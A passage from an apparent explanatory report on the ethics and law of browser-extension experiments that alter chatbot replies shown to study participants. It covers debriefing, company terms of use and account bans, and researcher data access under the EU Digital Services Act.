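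After the study, researchers have to tell people what they changed, but this may not undo the effects of the changes. In experiments that Ross, Lepper and Hubbard published in 1975, people received false feedback about how well they could tell real suicide notes from fake ones. After learning that the feedback was invented, they still tended to judge their ability by it. Telling them worked better when it included an explanation of how first impressions can survive such corrections.

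Researchers could show Nadia the most important changes beside the original replies, correct any factual errors and explain how the altered advice might have influenced her. A general statement that "some replies were altered" would be of little use to her. They should do the same for people who left the study early. The comparison could upset Nadia, so she should be able to discuss it with someone. She should also be able to withdraw her data now that she knows the study's purpose.

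If researchers want to know whether an effect lasts for four weeks after the swapping ends, fully explaining the study to participants on the last day of swapping could erase that effect. They can delay the explanation if the altered replies were merely more balanced, but they should correct a false statement about money, health or the law right away.

Participants can also discover what a study conceals before it ends. Agarwal and Sen registered their search experiment in a public database, which published the entry two days after recruitment began. The entry mentioned a group whose AI summaries the extension would hide, and a curious participant could have found it. Researchers can keep such details in the database's field for hidden information until the study ends, which preserves a dated record of the plan without revealing it.

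### Permission from the company

Nadia's consent doesn't bind OpenAI, whose terms of use in 2025 barred users from automatically extracting data or output. An extension that copies every reply may break this rule. Changing how a reply looks on Nadia's own screen is a less obvious breach, but most studies would also need a copy of the reply.

Breaking a website's terms isn't necessarily a crime. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a US federal court concluded that researchers who planned to use fake accounts to test websites for discrimination wouldn't break the main federal law against hacking merely by violating the sites' terms. A company could still sue for breach of contract or close accounts.

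The law on altering web pages is also unsettled in Germany. In July 2025, the Federal Court of Justice sent a long-running case about an ad blocker back to a lower court to examine more closely whether changing a page inside the browser infringes copyright in the site's code. A browser swap uses similar techniques, so researchers in Germany would need legal advice.

The best-known case of a company acting against a browser study involved New York University's Ad Observatory. Volunteers installed an extension that copied the political advertisements Facebook showed them and information about why they were targeted, without changing the page. In August 2021, Facebook disabled the researchers' accounts and cut off their access to its data tools.

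Facebook said the project collected data without authorisation and put users' privacy at risk. The researchers replied that they collected advertisements rather than private information about volunteers' friends. The privacy concern had some basis, since browser extensions can collect far more than their users realise. Facebook also suggested that an agreement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US regulator, required it to act, but an FTC official later wrote to the company that the agreement didn't prevent it from allowing good-faith research in the public interest.

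A chatbot company might instead close participants' accounts. Nadia could lose years of conversations and a paid subscription for a $40 study. Researchers should mention this risk on the consent page, help people save their chat histories beforehand and plan how to compensate anyone who loses an account.

Asking the company for permission first would reduce the danger, but the company could refuse or demand changes. Lam and colleagues discuss a platform giving auditors limited access to run their own experiment, but note that many auditors distrust such arrangements because they could compromise impartiality. A written agreement could help if it lets researchers publish without the company's approval and prevents the company from ending the study because it dislikes the early results.

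### Researcher access in the European Union

The EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers some legal rights against large companies. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) explains that the law imposes its strictest duties on very large online platforms and search engines, which the European Commission has designated because they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These services must assess risks to society, including to users' well-being, and undergo yearly independent audits.

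Article 40 of the law lets approved researchers request internal data from these services to study such risks. The detailed rules for these requests took effect in October 2025. Researchers must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can protect the data. A national regulator approves or rejects each request. A separate provision covers data that is already public on the service.

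Whether this applies to a chatbot depends on how the Commission classifies the chatbot. A standalone chatbot doesn't easily fit the definition of an online platform, because private conversations aren't published to other users. A chatbot that searches the web may count as a search engine. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature in 2025, well over the threshold, but the duties apply only once the Commission designates a service. A designation might also cover the search feature but not ordinary advice. The position of AI answers inside Google Search is clearer, because Google Search is already designated. Researchers should check the Commission's current list and the scope of each designation before planning a request.

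The access rules cover data. They don't give researchers a right to change what users see, and they don't require a company to allow a browser extension or run an experiment for outsiders. They could still help with a swap study, because the detailed rules mention A/B test results among the kinds of data researchers might request. If a designated company had already compared a more flattering assistant with a less flattering one, researchers could ask for the results, though these wouldn't show effects on beliefs if the test measured only clicks and return visits.

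Data from a company may also be wrong. Solarova and colleagues cite research that used TikTok accounts that had never commented on anything. For 34% of the videos shown to these accounts, TikTok said it recommended the video because the user had commented on similar ones. Solarova and colleagues also found that the companies' official audits used inconsistent methods and lacked technical depth. They recommend algorithm audits with simulated users, but these would not measure the effect on real people.
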